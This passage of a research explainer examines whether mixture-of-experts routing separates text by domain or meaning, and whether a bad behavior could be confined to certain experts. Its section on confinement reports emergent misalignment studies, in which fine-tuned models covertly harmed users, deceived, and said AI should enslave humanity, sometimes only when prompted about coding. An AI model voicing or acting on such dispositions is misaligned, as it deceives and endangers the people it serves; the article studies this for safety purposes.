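# Whether mixture-of-experts routing isolates behaviors by domain or meaning

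## How a mixture-of-experts model works and what isolation would require

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. Developers use this design to build language models that have a very large number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but take no more computation to run than much smaller models. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight language model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses this design. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

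Researchers dispute what the experts in trained models specialize in, though the word "expert" suggests a division by subject, like departments in a hospital. If models did divide their work this way, a developer might hope to keep a bad habit learned in one subject inside the experts for that subject, or to switch off the few experts that carry it. Whether either approach would work also depends on some mechanical details that the hospital comparison omits.

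### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries in Mixtral 8x7B, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mixtral of Experts*. The vector changes from layer to layer, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state there.

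Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the hidden state for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward network then processes each token's hidden state on its own. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write out in their account of the architecture. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalization, a layer turns its input h into its output in two additions:

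h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output layer converts it into a score for every possible next token. Because layers only add to the stream, what one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. An expert that runs in layer 10 can therefore affect what happens in layer 30.

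### The router

In a dense model each layer has one feed-forward network, and every token passes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer has N feed-forward networks in its place, with separate weights, and a router that selects among them. The router is usually a single matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the token's hidden state x gives one score per expert, called a logit:

r = Wx

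The model keeps the k highest logits and runs only those experts, which is top-k routing. It then converts the kept logits into gate weights by a softmax: raise e to the power of each logit and divide by the sum of the results. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its gate weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not select.

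Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the logits for some token come out as 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Expert | Logit | e to that power | Gate weight, softmax over the selected two | Gate weight, softmax over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | does not run | does not run |
| 4 | −1 | 0.37 | does not run | does not run |

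Mixtral uses the weights in the fourth column, so the output would be 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). Other models compute the softmax over all the experts and don't rescale the weights of the selected ones, as in the fifth column. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) explains that this shrinks the layer's update when the router scores the experts almost equally. The two weights in the fifth column add up to 0.88, but they would add up to only 0.55 if the logits were 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1.

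A small change in the hidden state can abruptly change which experts are selected. If the third logit in the example rises from 0.99 to 1.01, expert 3 replaces expert 2 entirely, with a gate weight of about 0.27, although the hidden state has hardly changed. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, called such jumps "theoretically scary" but had not found them to be a problem in practice. They are at least a nuisance for isolation, because a small change made during fine-tuning can send a token to an expert that the training never updated.

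Routing happens separately for every token at every layer. Mixtral has 32 layers, each with its own router and eight experts, and each router selects two of the eight. That allows 28 pairs per layer and about 10⁴⁶ routes through the whole model. Expert 3 in one layer has no special connection to expert 3 in the next. Two tokens in the same sentence can take different routes, and so can the same word in two different sentences. Wang and colleagues put "apple" into an everyday context and a coding context and found that the selected experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones.

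A model has at most a scattered set of experts in each layer that medical tokens use more often than other tokens do, rather than a single "medical expert". Nobody assigns these roles in ordinary training. According to ElKady and colleagues, experts develop whatever roles they have from the data, the training objective, and the size and number of the experts.

### Sparsity, shared experts and load balancing

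*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) defines sparsity as the number of experts a model runs per token divided by the total, so a lower figure means a sparser model. Mixtral runs 2 of 8, or 25%. Recent models are much sparser. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, runs 16 of 896, or 1.8%, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. All but one of its 93 layers have experts, for a total of more than 82,000.

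A token always uses a larger fraction of the model's parameters than of its experts, because every token also uses the parameters outside the experts. In Mixtral, each token uses 13 billion of 47 billion parameters and two of the eight experts in each layer. The six unused experts per layer hold the other 34 billion, so one expert per layer comes to roughly 5.7 billion across the model. That leaves less than 2 billion for attention, embeddings (the table that turns tokens into their first vectors), normalization, the routers and the output layer. Nearly all of Mixtral's parameters are therefore in its experts, but every token passes through the remainder, so a change there can affect every subject.

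Some designs deliberately enlarge the set of parameters that every token uses. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduced shared experts, which run on every token alongside the experts the router selects. They are meant to hold widely useful knowledge so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it and can specialize more. For the purposes of isolation, shared experts belong with attention among the shared parameters, because routing cannot keep a token away from them. The same design also splits the routed experts into smaller ones and runs more of them. Splitting 16 experts into 64 quarter-sized ones, and selecting eight instead of two, raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to 4,426,165,368 with about the same amount of computation.

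Left to itself, a router tends to settle on a few favorites. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the imbalance feeds on itself: an expert that gets more tokens gets more training, improves faster, and so gets more tokens still. Load balancing is training pressure against this. A common form adds a penalty to the training objective,

α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it, and α sets the strength. With four experts in equal use and one selected per token, the sum times N is 1. If one expert takes everything, it is 4. The penalty has a cost, as ElKady and colleagues point out, because some tokens end up with experts that suit them less well, and too much balancing erodes specialization.

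Load balancing also limits how exclusive an expert can be. If the load in Kimi K3 were perfectly even, each routed expert would process 1.8% of all tokens. If a behavior shows up in one token in ten thousand, even an expert that processed all of those tokens would mostly process others, which would make up nearly all of its load.

### From interference to efficiency

The design was originally meant to achieve something close to isolation. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues noted that when a single network is trained on several subtasks, learning one interferes with the others. They proposed using separate expert networks and a gating network that allocates each case to experts, so that after an error the weight changes are "localized to these experts (and the gating network)". On a small task, telling four vowels apart from two sound frequencies,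 their mixtures reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks, with the same accuracy. Different experts handled different pairs of vowels.

Modern language models use experts mainly to reduce computation. Shazeer and colleagues made the case for this in 2017 with layers of up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which ran on each input. This change of purpose brought back a feature that Jacobs and colleagues had argued against in 1991. They noted that when a system adds up its experts' outputs, each expert learns to correct whatever error the others leave, so a change in one alters what the others should do. They therefore chose a training objective that made the experts compete to produce the whole answer alone. The formula y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) is the kind of sum they wanted to avoid. Top-k routing limits how many experts' outputs are added together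 for any one token, but those experts are still trained jointly.

### Why confinement would matter

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it can change much more than the behavior those examples cover. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's press summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, for example, it replied that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

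*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training data consisted of secure code, or of insecure code framed as educational. Training on code, even insecure code, was therefore not enough to cause it. The model seems to have generalized something like a willingness to harm the user without saying so. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the finding on GPT-4o, where misalignment rose on all six of the paper's benchmarks, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on deception. However, the same paper cites work that found no such effect in Qwen3-32B, a dense model, after training on insecure code.

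Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, another dense model. In a dense model, misalignment can spread from code to philosophy because the same weights process both. In a mixture-of-experts model, it might stay confined to code if code tokens and questions about philosophy used different groups of experts, and if training altered only the group used for code. Researchers have since tried the same kind of fine-tuning on mixture-of-experts models, including two from the Qwen family in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

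Many fine-tuning experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A weight matrix in a Mixtral expert measures 4,096 by 14,336 and holds 58.7 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by r and the other r by 14,336. With r = 32, the setting in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, LoRA trains about 590,000 numbers, or 1% as many. LoRA can restrict an update to certain experts, but only if the experimenter chooses to add matrices to those experts and nowhere else. Additions to the attention matrices affect every token, just as ordinary training would.

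### Three conditions

"Isolation" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others. Here, a behavior counts as isolated in a group of experts only if it meets three conditions.

Selective use requires that the experts run when the model shows the behavior, with gate weights large enough to matter, and seldom run otherwise. Running whenever the behavior appears is not enough, because a shared expert always runs and would pass that test for every behavior.

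Confined writing requires training to put the behavior into the chosen experts and nowhere else. In the 1991 proposal, training also changed the gating network, and in a language model it normally changes the attention and embedding weights too. A developer can ensure confined writing by freezing everything outside the chosen experts. This does not ensure selective use, because the developer can still train the behavior into experts that process half of all text.

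Clean removal requires that taking the experts away removes the behavior and little else. The usual test is ablation, which means switching a component off to see what the model loses. Experts can be ablated in at least two ways. In the worked example, setting the output of expert 1 to zero leaves only 0.27 E₂(x), a much weaker update. Preventing the router from selecting expert 1 instead makes experts 2 and 3 run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, because their logits also differ by one. The first method risks mistaking the effect of a weaker update for the loss of what expert 1 specifically contributed. The second brings in expert 3, which might carry some of the same behavior.

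A behavior can also seem to be gone when it is not. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of harmless, helpful conduct. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. But when a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions, one of these models still gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers to two of the eight. The experiment used retraining, not ablation, but a test of either has to include the circumstances in which the model learned the behavior. Otherwise it may show only that the behavior has become harder to trigger.

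### Domains and dispositions

The kind of behavior to be isolated also matters. A domain is a broad subject or source of text, such as medicine, code or novels. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many subjects, such as refusing, deceiving or relying on documents the user has supplied. Insecure code involves both a domain and a disposition, and Betley and colleagues' result was alarming because the disposition spread to subjects other than code.

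A router can separate cases only by differences in its input. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, showed this on a vowel task by changing what the gating network received. The network divided the cases roughly by the position of the speaker's tongue when it received only sound frequencies. When it also received the speaker's identity, it tended to group speakers into men, women and children, with one expert taking 84% of the men and another 87% of the children. In a language model, the router's input is the hidden state, and because the router is a linear map, tokens with similar hidden states get similar logits.

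On this account, routing can separate text by domain more easily than by a property like honesty. Medical text is full of medical words, so its hidden states differ from those of a novel from the first layer on. An honest and a dishonest answer about the same drug may share almost all of their words. They would be routed differently only if the hidden state at some layer encodes the difference, and does so in a direction that affects the router's scores. Both are possible, because attention can carry a lot of context into a token's hidden state. But a model could send medicine and code to quite different experts and still send honest and dishonest medical answers to the same ones.

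## What the router responds to: words, grammar or meaning

A token's hidden state can reflect the word itself, its grammatical role, its sense in the sentence and the subject of the surrounding text. Any of these could determine which experts run. Their effects are hard to separate in ordinary text, because a medical article differs from a novel in its words, grammar and subject. The first analyses of trained language models counted which tokens each expert received, and mostly concluded that routers sort tokens by word form or grammar and that subject has little effect. Later experiments kept the word fixed, changed the surrounding text, and found that context also affects routing, though less in the first layers than in later ones.

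### Counting the tokens each expert receives

*ST-MoE* (2022) examined a model with an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Each had six layers with 32 experts apiece. In training, numbered placeholders marked missing stretches of text in the encoder's input, and the decoder had to supply the missing words. In the encoder, some experts received mostly punctuation, and others mostly articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, numbers, or words for colors and positions. These examples were hand-picked, and many other experts showed no clear pattern.

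*ST-MoE* quantifies routing only for the placeholders, using its entropy, which is zero if they all go to one expert and 3.5 if they spread evenly over 32. Raising e to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally used experts, which is between three and nine in the encoder's layers and about 30 in every decoder layer. The decoder's experts did not specialize by word class either. *ST-MoE* suggests that the training task was partly responsible, because placeholders made up a large fraction of the decoder's tokens. Mixtral and most later language models have only a decoder, but they learn from ordinary running text, so neither the encoder result nor the decoder result applies to them directly. In a multilingual version of the model, experts again divided tokens by word class and not by language, and one expert received both "for" and the French "pour".

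Jiang and colleagues looked for specialization by subject in Mixtral. They measured how the model divided tokens from each source in the Pile, a public text collection, among its eight experts in the first, middle and last layers. The shares were very similar for scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of synthetic math problems, differed slightly. But when they colored tokens by expert, they saw that "self" in Python code and "Question" in English often went through a single expert, and that indentation in code always went to the same experts.

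They also counted how often neighboring tokens had the same top expert, and the results fit a purely word-based account less well. If the experts were equally common and each token's top expert were independent of its neighbor's, the rate would be 12.5%. It was about 14% in the first layer but 24 to 28% in layer 15, depending on the source of the text. Neighboring tokens are usually different words but share most of their context, so context may already have affected the choice of expert in Mixtral's middle layers. Uneven use of the experts would also raise the rate, and Jiang and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

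*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), a study mainly of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also found that routing across Pile sources stayed close to each source's share of the text. But an expert can specialize and still receive similar shares of text from different sources. For example, an expert that took "cell" from biology, "proof" from mathematics and "duty" from philosophy might receive about the same share of text from each field.

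Xue, Zheng and colleagues stated the word-based view most strongly in *OpenMoE* (February 2024). They trained a family of models, also called OpenMoE, and compared routing by data source, programming language, human language, task, position in the text and token ID (a token's number in the model's vocabulary). Most experts received similar shares of every data source, and of programming languages as different as Assembly and Python. Routing differed more between human languages. Simplified and traditional Chinese both went disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean to expert 14.

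The clearest pattern was by token ID. The token "ed" appears in both "preferred" and "led", and "an" appears in both "an apple" and "another", yet each went mostly to the same few experts wherever it appeared. Similar words also shared experts, with "have", "has" and "had" going to expert 30 and "can", "will" and "would" to expert 31. Xue and colleagues concluded that the model routes by token ID instead of "high-level semantics" and called this context-independent specialization. They also found it in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, whose experts they suspected had started as copies of a single dense network.

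Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested for grammatical specialization more systematically. They ran 5,000 English sentences with part-of-speech labels through six models. For each part of speech in each layer, they measured the share of tokens handled by the top experts for that part of speech, counting as many experts as the model runs per token. Mixtral runs two of eight experts, so even routing would give 25%, but the average was 50%. Phi-3.5-MoE runs two of 16, so even routing would give 12.5%, but in one layer the top two handled 85% of punctuation. An expert that handles a large share of all tokens would raise this score, so they also compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the full set of sentences. The mixes differed in all six models, though they cautioned that this second measure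 is hard to interpret.

They then trained a small classifier to guess a token's part of speech from only the list of experts it had passed through. The classifier was right 75 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, but guessing each word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time. A router that responded only to the word could therefore produce the same results. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) cites an experiment by Nuriyev and Kulp that reconstructed input tokens from expert selections alone with 91.2% accuracy. Showing that grammar matters apart from vocabulary would require separate results for words such as "run" and "light", which can be more than one part of speech.

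### When a preference for words looks like a preference for subjects

In OLMoE-1B-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2024, routing varies more with the source of the text than it does in Mixtral or OpenMoE. Each of its 16 layers runs 8 of 64 experts per token, so even routing would send 12.5% of any source's tokens to each expert. On specialized sources, some experts received far more than that and others far less. In the first layer, one expert ran on nearly every token from scientific papers. General web text was spread much more evenly. On the same measure, Mixtral's experts stayed close to their even share of 25% for every source.

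The developers also measured how often each token had a given expert as its top choice. In layer 7, one expert was the top choice for "Jesus" 98% of the time and for "God" 90%. Another was the top choice for most occurrences of "brother", "daughter" and "father", and a third for "Iraq", "Lebanon" and "Egypt". Grammar doesn't explain these groups, since "God" and "father" are both nouns but have different top experts. The groups reflect what the words mean, though possibly only what they usually mean. A router can therefore route by token ID, ignoring context, and still group words by their usual meaning.

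Experts' preferences for words and for sources were connected. The expert that received family words was among the three most active in layer 7 on books. Another, which received measurement terms such as "GHz", was active on scientific papers and code but not on books. Differences in vocabulary alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a layer runs one expert per token, and expert A receives 90% of equals signs and line breaks and 10% of all other tokens, whatever the kind of text. If those two symbols make up 20% of tokens in code and 2% in novels, expert A receives 26% of all tokens in code but only about 12% in novels.

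| Text | Share of all tokens that are symbols going to A | Share that are other tokens going to A | Total going to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.20 × 90% = 18% | 0.80 × 10% = 8% | 26% |
| Novels | 0.02 × 90% = 1.8% | 0.98 × 10% = 9.8% | 11.6% |

An equals sign in a novel is exactly as likely to reach Expert A as an equals sign in a program. Expert A looks like a code expert because code contains more of the tokens routed to it, so it receives more than twice the share of code that it does of novels. Xue and colleagues gave the same explanation for Expert 21 in OpenMoE, a real model. That expert received more code and mathematics than other text, and its most frequent tokens included the equals sign and the line break.

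Whether an expert responds to words or meaning matters for isolation, because an expert that responds to medical words would process good and bad medical advice alike. Comparing the same words across domains shows which kind of preference an expert has. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for individual neurons inside the experts and found that most of the difference between domains remained on words that all the domains shared.

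### Keeping the word and changing its context

Words with two senses allow a cleaner test. Each item in the Word-in-Context benchmark is a pair of sentences that use the same word, either in the same sense or in different senses, such as "cell" in a sentence about prisons and in one about blood. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, ran such pairs through DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models and measured how many experts the two occurrences of the word shared. They shared fewer when the senses differed, most clearly in the middle layers. A router that ignored context would give the same overlap for both kinds of pair.

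This shows that context affects routing, but not necessarily that the sense of the word does. Two sentences that use "cell" in the same sense probably also share other words, such as "blood" or "tissue", and attention can bring traces of those words into the hidden state for "cell". In a second experiment, Olson and colleagues kept the sentence fixed, replaced the target word with a similar or a dissimilar one, and again found statistically significant evidence of routing by meaning. This result alone would also fit a router that ignored context and grouped words by their usual meaning, as in OLMoE's lists. The first experiment rules that out for these models, but the two together don't show whether the router responds to the sense of a word or to the general topic around it.

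Wang and colleagues, whose "apple" comparison used gpt-oss-20b, also placed a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts and again found that expert use in deep layers depended on context. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a more extreme case. When the word "bank" appeared after "muddy river" and after "The central", the two cases shared only 14% of the experts involved at the first two routing steps, and 33% at the third. This result comes from one pair of phrases in a model built for the study, so it shows that routing can depend this much on context but is weaker evidence that it usually does.

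### Why similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation for all of these patterns, which follows from the router being a linear map. Take two tokens with hidden states x₁ and x₂. The router multiplies each by the same matrix W, so the difference between their logits depends only on the difference between their hidden states:

Wx₁ − Wx₂ = W(x₁ − x₂)

If ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the router's weight matrix W can stretch a vector, then two tokens' router logits differ by at most ‖W‖ times the distance between their hidden states. Tokens with nearly identical hidden states therefore get nearly identical logits, regardless of what words they are or what text they come from.

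Their Proposition 1 sharpens this bound. In real text, hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along the r most important of these directions, and let I − Π keep the remainder. The proposition is:

‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(x₁ − x₂)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(x₁ − x₂)‖

The first term on the right is how strongly the router responds to the main directions, multiplied by how far apart the two tokens are along them. The second is the contribution of the remaining directions. When that contribution is small, two tokens that are close along the main directions get similar logits. The proof splits x₁ − x₂ into a part along the main directions and a part along the remaining ones, then uses the triangle inequality.

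The converse is not guaranteed, because hidden states that are far apart can produce the same logits. Suppose hidden states have three entries, and a router for two experts has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) both produce the logits 2 and 1, because both rows have a zero in the third position. In Mixtral, W has eight rows and a hidden state has 4,096 entries, so a hidden state can change in at least 4,088 independent directions without changing any logit.

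Wang and colleagues found the pattern this implies when they compared pairs of tokens in the middle layers of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar logits, while tokens with different hidden states sometimes had similar logits too. In their abstract, they call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity of expert use, but the proposition and the data support only "sufficient".

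However, the bound applies to logits, and top-k routing can turn a small difference in logits into a different selection of experts. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the hidden states at the tenth layer of each model they tested. The highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The choice of lower-ranked experts thus depends on fine details of the hidden state, which makes it harder to keep a behavior within a fixed set of experts.

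The proposition leaves open which differences between texts fall along the directions that affect routing. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* addresses this by splitting each hidden state into a part that determines routing and a part that has no effect on it. In six model architectures, language, token identity and position were encoded mostly in the part with no effect, while the part that determines routing encoded something more abstract. The same token, such as a colon, took different routes depending on its function. These results are hard to reconcile with Nuriyev and Kulp's success in recovering words from expert selections, though their method may have combined weak traces of the word from many layers.

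### Subjects as a guide to expert use

If similar hidden states are routed to similar experts, texts from different domains should use different experts to the extent that their hidden states differ. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 passages of general web text and 100 passages of mathematical web text. Passages with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts, and pairs drawn from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states. We should therefore expect broad domain preferences like those found in OLMoE. These preferences may affect only a small share of the routing, however, since *The Illusion of Specialization* found that a small group of experts receives most of the routing in every subject of the MMLU exam.

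The subject of a text predicts routing much less well in finer comparisons. Wang and colleagues took 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and measured which experts processed them in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routed tokens. The overlap between two lists is the number of experts on both divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 40 with 30 in common contain 50 experts in total, so their overlap is 60%.

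Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped considerably more. Which model wrote a solution therefore mattered about as much as which problem it solved.

Whether an overlap of 60% is high depends on how many experts it takes to handle 80% of the tokens. Two random lists would overlap by about a third if each contained half the experts in a layer, and by about two thirds if each contained four fifths of them. The experiment is good evidence that routing doesn't follow the content of a problem in any simple way. But all 30 problems came from competition mathematics, so the result has little bearing on whether routing can separate mathematics from medicine.

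Routing can still carry information about the particular problem. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compared the experts that a Qwen model used each time it produced the token that ends a message. Over ten problems from the BRUMO25 mathematics set, the routes grouped by problem, with less than 5% mixing between neighboring groups. The token was always the same, so the differences must have come from the preceding text. A single model wrote all the answers, which removed the variation in style that Wang and colleagues had found to matter so much.

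Expert use can also change when a model goes from processing a prompt to generating text. Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests: to explain two concepts in the same style, to explain one concept in plain and in mathematical language, or to solve a competition problem in two languages. The two prompts in each pair used nearly the same experts. During generation, some pairs stayed similar while others diverged sharply, and similarity on the prompt did not predict which pairs would diverge. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the earlier counts, which mostly covered existing text. Antoine and colleagues, for example, list the lack of generated tokens as a limitation of their study. A behavior such as deception appears in what the model writes, so measuring prompts alone could miss the experts involved.

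### How depth changes the answer

Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE's routing ignored context because the model had too little training. Xue and colleagues report that its 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as guessing on two benchmarks. It scored about 26% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 49.8% on Word-in-Context, where chance is 50%. Word-in-Context tests whether a model can tell when a word is used in two different senses, and a model that can't do this is unlikely to route the two senses differently. However, the two dense models they compared it with also scored about 50% on Word-in-Context, so the test may have been too hard for small models at the time. Too little training of OpenMoE also doesn't explain why Xue and colleagues found the same kind of routing in DeepSeek-MoE.

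Xue and colleagues' method may have contributed to their conclusion that token identity dominates routing. They showed results mainly for one layer, the third with experts, because they had noticed no significant differences between layers. Some of their example tokens, such as "ed", are also word fragments with little meaning for context to change. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality* criticizes the lack of a rigorous breakdown by layer and supplies one for a model generating code. In that model, token identity dominated routing in the layers nearest the input but not in the middle layers. The part-of-speech results are consistent with this. In three of the six models, the classifier lost more accuracy without the first layers' expert choices than without the last layers', so the early choices contained more information about the token.

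This fits how hidden states develop. In the first layer, a token's hidden state contains little information about the surrounding text, and each later layer adds more. By the middle layers, different words can have similar hidden states if they play similar roles, and the same word can have quite different hidden states in different contexts. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality* also cites a study of multilingual models that routed different languages to different experts in the early layers, to shared experts in the middle layers, and to different experts again toward the end. If honest and dishonest answers with similar wording are routed differently at all, the difference is unlikely to appear in the first layers and more plausible in the middle ones.

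In the last layers, routing depends increasingly on what the model is about to produce. The OLMoE paper found that expert choice in later layers was more closely tied to the next token than to the current one. "Mixtral of Experts" had already reported a hint of this. It found that indentation patterns were clearest in the first and last layers, where hidden states are most closely related to the model's input and output.

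This can make unrelated prompts look alike. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage on the history of Wimbledon, and found that the model used almost the same experts for both in the deeper layers. They suggest that the final hidden states for very different prompts converge because the model begins its answers in nearly the same way whatever the request, with a fixed formatting sequence and a phrase like "We need to". The effect weakened when they removed the chat formatting, and ERNIE-4.5-21B, which does not have the same reasoning format, showed no comparable effect.

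They also tested whether the less-used experts mattered. In each of the last layers, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that were busiest on a single handwritten paragraph. When they did this to the last two layers, the model's prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when the test text also included answers. Testing only on prompts would have suggested that the other 20 experts in each of those layers did almost nothing.

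## What a single expert contains

An expert could apply one operation to every token it receives, or handle legal and medical tokens in unrelated ways, so knowing which tokens reach it does not tell us what it does with them. Four studies from 2026 describe experts differently: as performing a single narrow task, as bundling unrelated features, as belonging to a core that serves every subject, and as mixing neurons that matter to different domains. These differences matter for isolation because switching off an expert removes everything it contains.

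Every expert is a small network with its own neurons. Given a hidden state x, each neuron j computes a number, its activation aⱼ(x), and multiplies a fixed vector wⱼ by it. The expert's output is the sum of the results:

E(x) = Σ aⱼ(x)wⱼ

Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, which makes 65,536 per layer.

### One narrow task per expert

Herbst and colleagues began with single neurons. They used k-sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from the activations of only k neurons. The method picks the neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens that show the concept and tokens that don't. If the classifier does well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept, but if it needs 64, the information is spread across many neurons.

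They ran this test on 12 models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts, for 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The best single neuron often scored close to 1 in mixture-of-experts models, but usually much lower in dense models. OLMoE uses about a billion parameters per token but beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many. Sparser mixture-of-experts models also did better than Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token.

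Part of this advantage may come from the test. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result over all layers and, in mixture-of-experts models, over all experts, so models with many experts had more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received. As they acknowledge, the router had already partly sorted these tokens, which can leave an expert with an uneven mix of tokens that show the concept and tokens that don't. If 90% of an expert's tokens show the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept scores 0.95.

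They then moved from neurons to whole experts. For each expert, they found the 20 passages in which it had its largest effect on the residual stream, measured as the gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to generate a one-sentence label from these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely. To test the label, they used the same model to pick out which of 20 other passages fit it. The expert was active in ten of these passages, and the other ten came from other experts in the layer. Most labels scored above 0.8 in the layers tested from OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

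The labels mostly describe small tasks. An expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX brackets, and one in an early layer continues chemical words after fragments like "amine". An expert in ERNIE responds to "and" in phrases like "boots and the like". Some labels do resemble domains, such as patents and legal documents for one OLMoE expert. Some are very narrow, such as Iran's provinces, counties and districts for one Qwen expert. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks that often happen to occur in one domain.

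As a numerical check, they grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar words and measured how far the words each expert promoted departed from the average for its layer. In late layers the departure was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence against broad domain experts. But they measured it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can never increase when categories are merged. The finer clusters were not exact subdivisions of the coarser ones, so this rule doesn't strictly apply, but we should still expect finer clusters to give a higher score whatever the experts do.

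They also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. Working only from the labels, Gemini wrote sentences containing a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". The test covered 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, with 20 sentences each. A word's final score is a product of the residual stream and that word's output vector. Because the stream is the sum of what every component added, the score can be divided into a share for each expert, although the normalization step has to be approximated. In most cases, the labeled expert's share of the target word's score was among the eight largest in its layer.

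This is weaker evidence than it seems. OLMoE runs only eight of the 64 experts in each layer and the rest add nothing, so any expert that runs and helps the target word at all is among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the labeled expert was inactive 80% of the time, but random routing would leave it inactive 87.5% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the labeled experts ran consistently on their own sentences, where chance would be 12.5%. The labels are therefore at least partly accurate about when an expert runs. These results don't show whether the model needs the expert for that job, and Herbst and colleagues themselves recommend ablation as a further check.

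If experts do perform narrow tasks, removing one might cleanly remove its task, but not necessarily a domain or a disposition. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets, for example, presumably does so whether the mathematics inside them is right or wrong.

### Unrelated features in one expert

Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts have no single function because text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. They asked whether the categories that share an expert are related, like anatomy and diseases, or unrelated.

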